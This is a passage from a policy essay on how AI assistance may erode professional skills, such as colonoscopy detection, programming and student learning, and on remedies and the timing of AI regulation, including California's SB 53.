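**Detection.** The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations that doctors did without the software before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found a potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers could see this decline only because the centres still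 did some examinations without AI, so a hospital that always used it would have no record of such a decline.

**Attribution.** The Polish study did not assign doctors at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed. Chance is also hard to rule out with few examinations. Researchers need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and another 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. A doctor who does 300 a year would have to work without AI for nearly three years to complete the second set.

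Experiments can help. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and gave a randomly chosen half AI assistance. Those with AI averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This is good evidence that AI can make it harder to learn a skill, but a single session provides little evidence about whether experts lose skills they have had for years.

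Even with better evidence, correction would probably stall because no one has the authority to require it. The FDA and its European counterparts judge whether a medical device is safe and effective in use, but not what happens to a doctor's ability when it is switched off. Medical boards license individual doctors and mostly act on complaints. Programmers have no licensing body. Employers could already require practice without AI, but no one can force them to.

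Correcting a harm requires someone with a reason to act, and the hospital has little. Trials have generally found that the software helps doctors find more growths while it is on, so a hospital that acted would give up a benefit now to avoid a loss that might never appear in its figures. A patient whose growth was missed may never find out. The company selling the software gains if doctors cannot work without it.

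The remedies are fairly inexpensive. Airline pilots face a similar problem with autopilots, and the FAA requires them to pass regular checks, often in simulators. In 2013 it also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Hospitals could likewise have clinicians do some examinations without AI and record the results. Changing the design of AI tools may also help. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. On an unaided exam, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

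If hospitals adopted AI more slowly, more doctors would still be working without it, which would make it easier to compare them with doctors who use it. But someone would have to record how well the doctors did, and nobody is required to do that.

### Could rules come too early?

A serious objection to giving regulators more power now is that acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this as a dilemma, because waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 might have been of little use for governing the agents of 2026. Large companies can also hire people to comply with a bad rule and then defend it against smaller rivals. And a regulator with broad powers and poor evidence may block useful products, as Peltzman argued about new drugs.

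Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a solution because it requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. This is a good solution for rules about information, since a mistaken duty to report incidents wastes some staff time and a legislature can repeal it without anyone having to rebuild a factory. A ban or licence requirement needs more justification, though not as much if officials can lift it quickly.

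But a law meant to gather evidence can fail to collect the right evidence. Because of SB 53's threshold, no one was required to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state. The authority to revise a rule therefore matters as much as the authority to make it. The Montreal Protocol began with weak limits but included a process for tightening them. California's Department of Technology may recommend changes to which companies SB 53 covers, but the legislature has to pass them.
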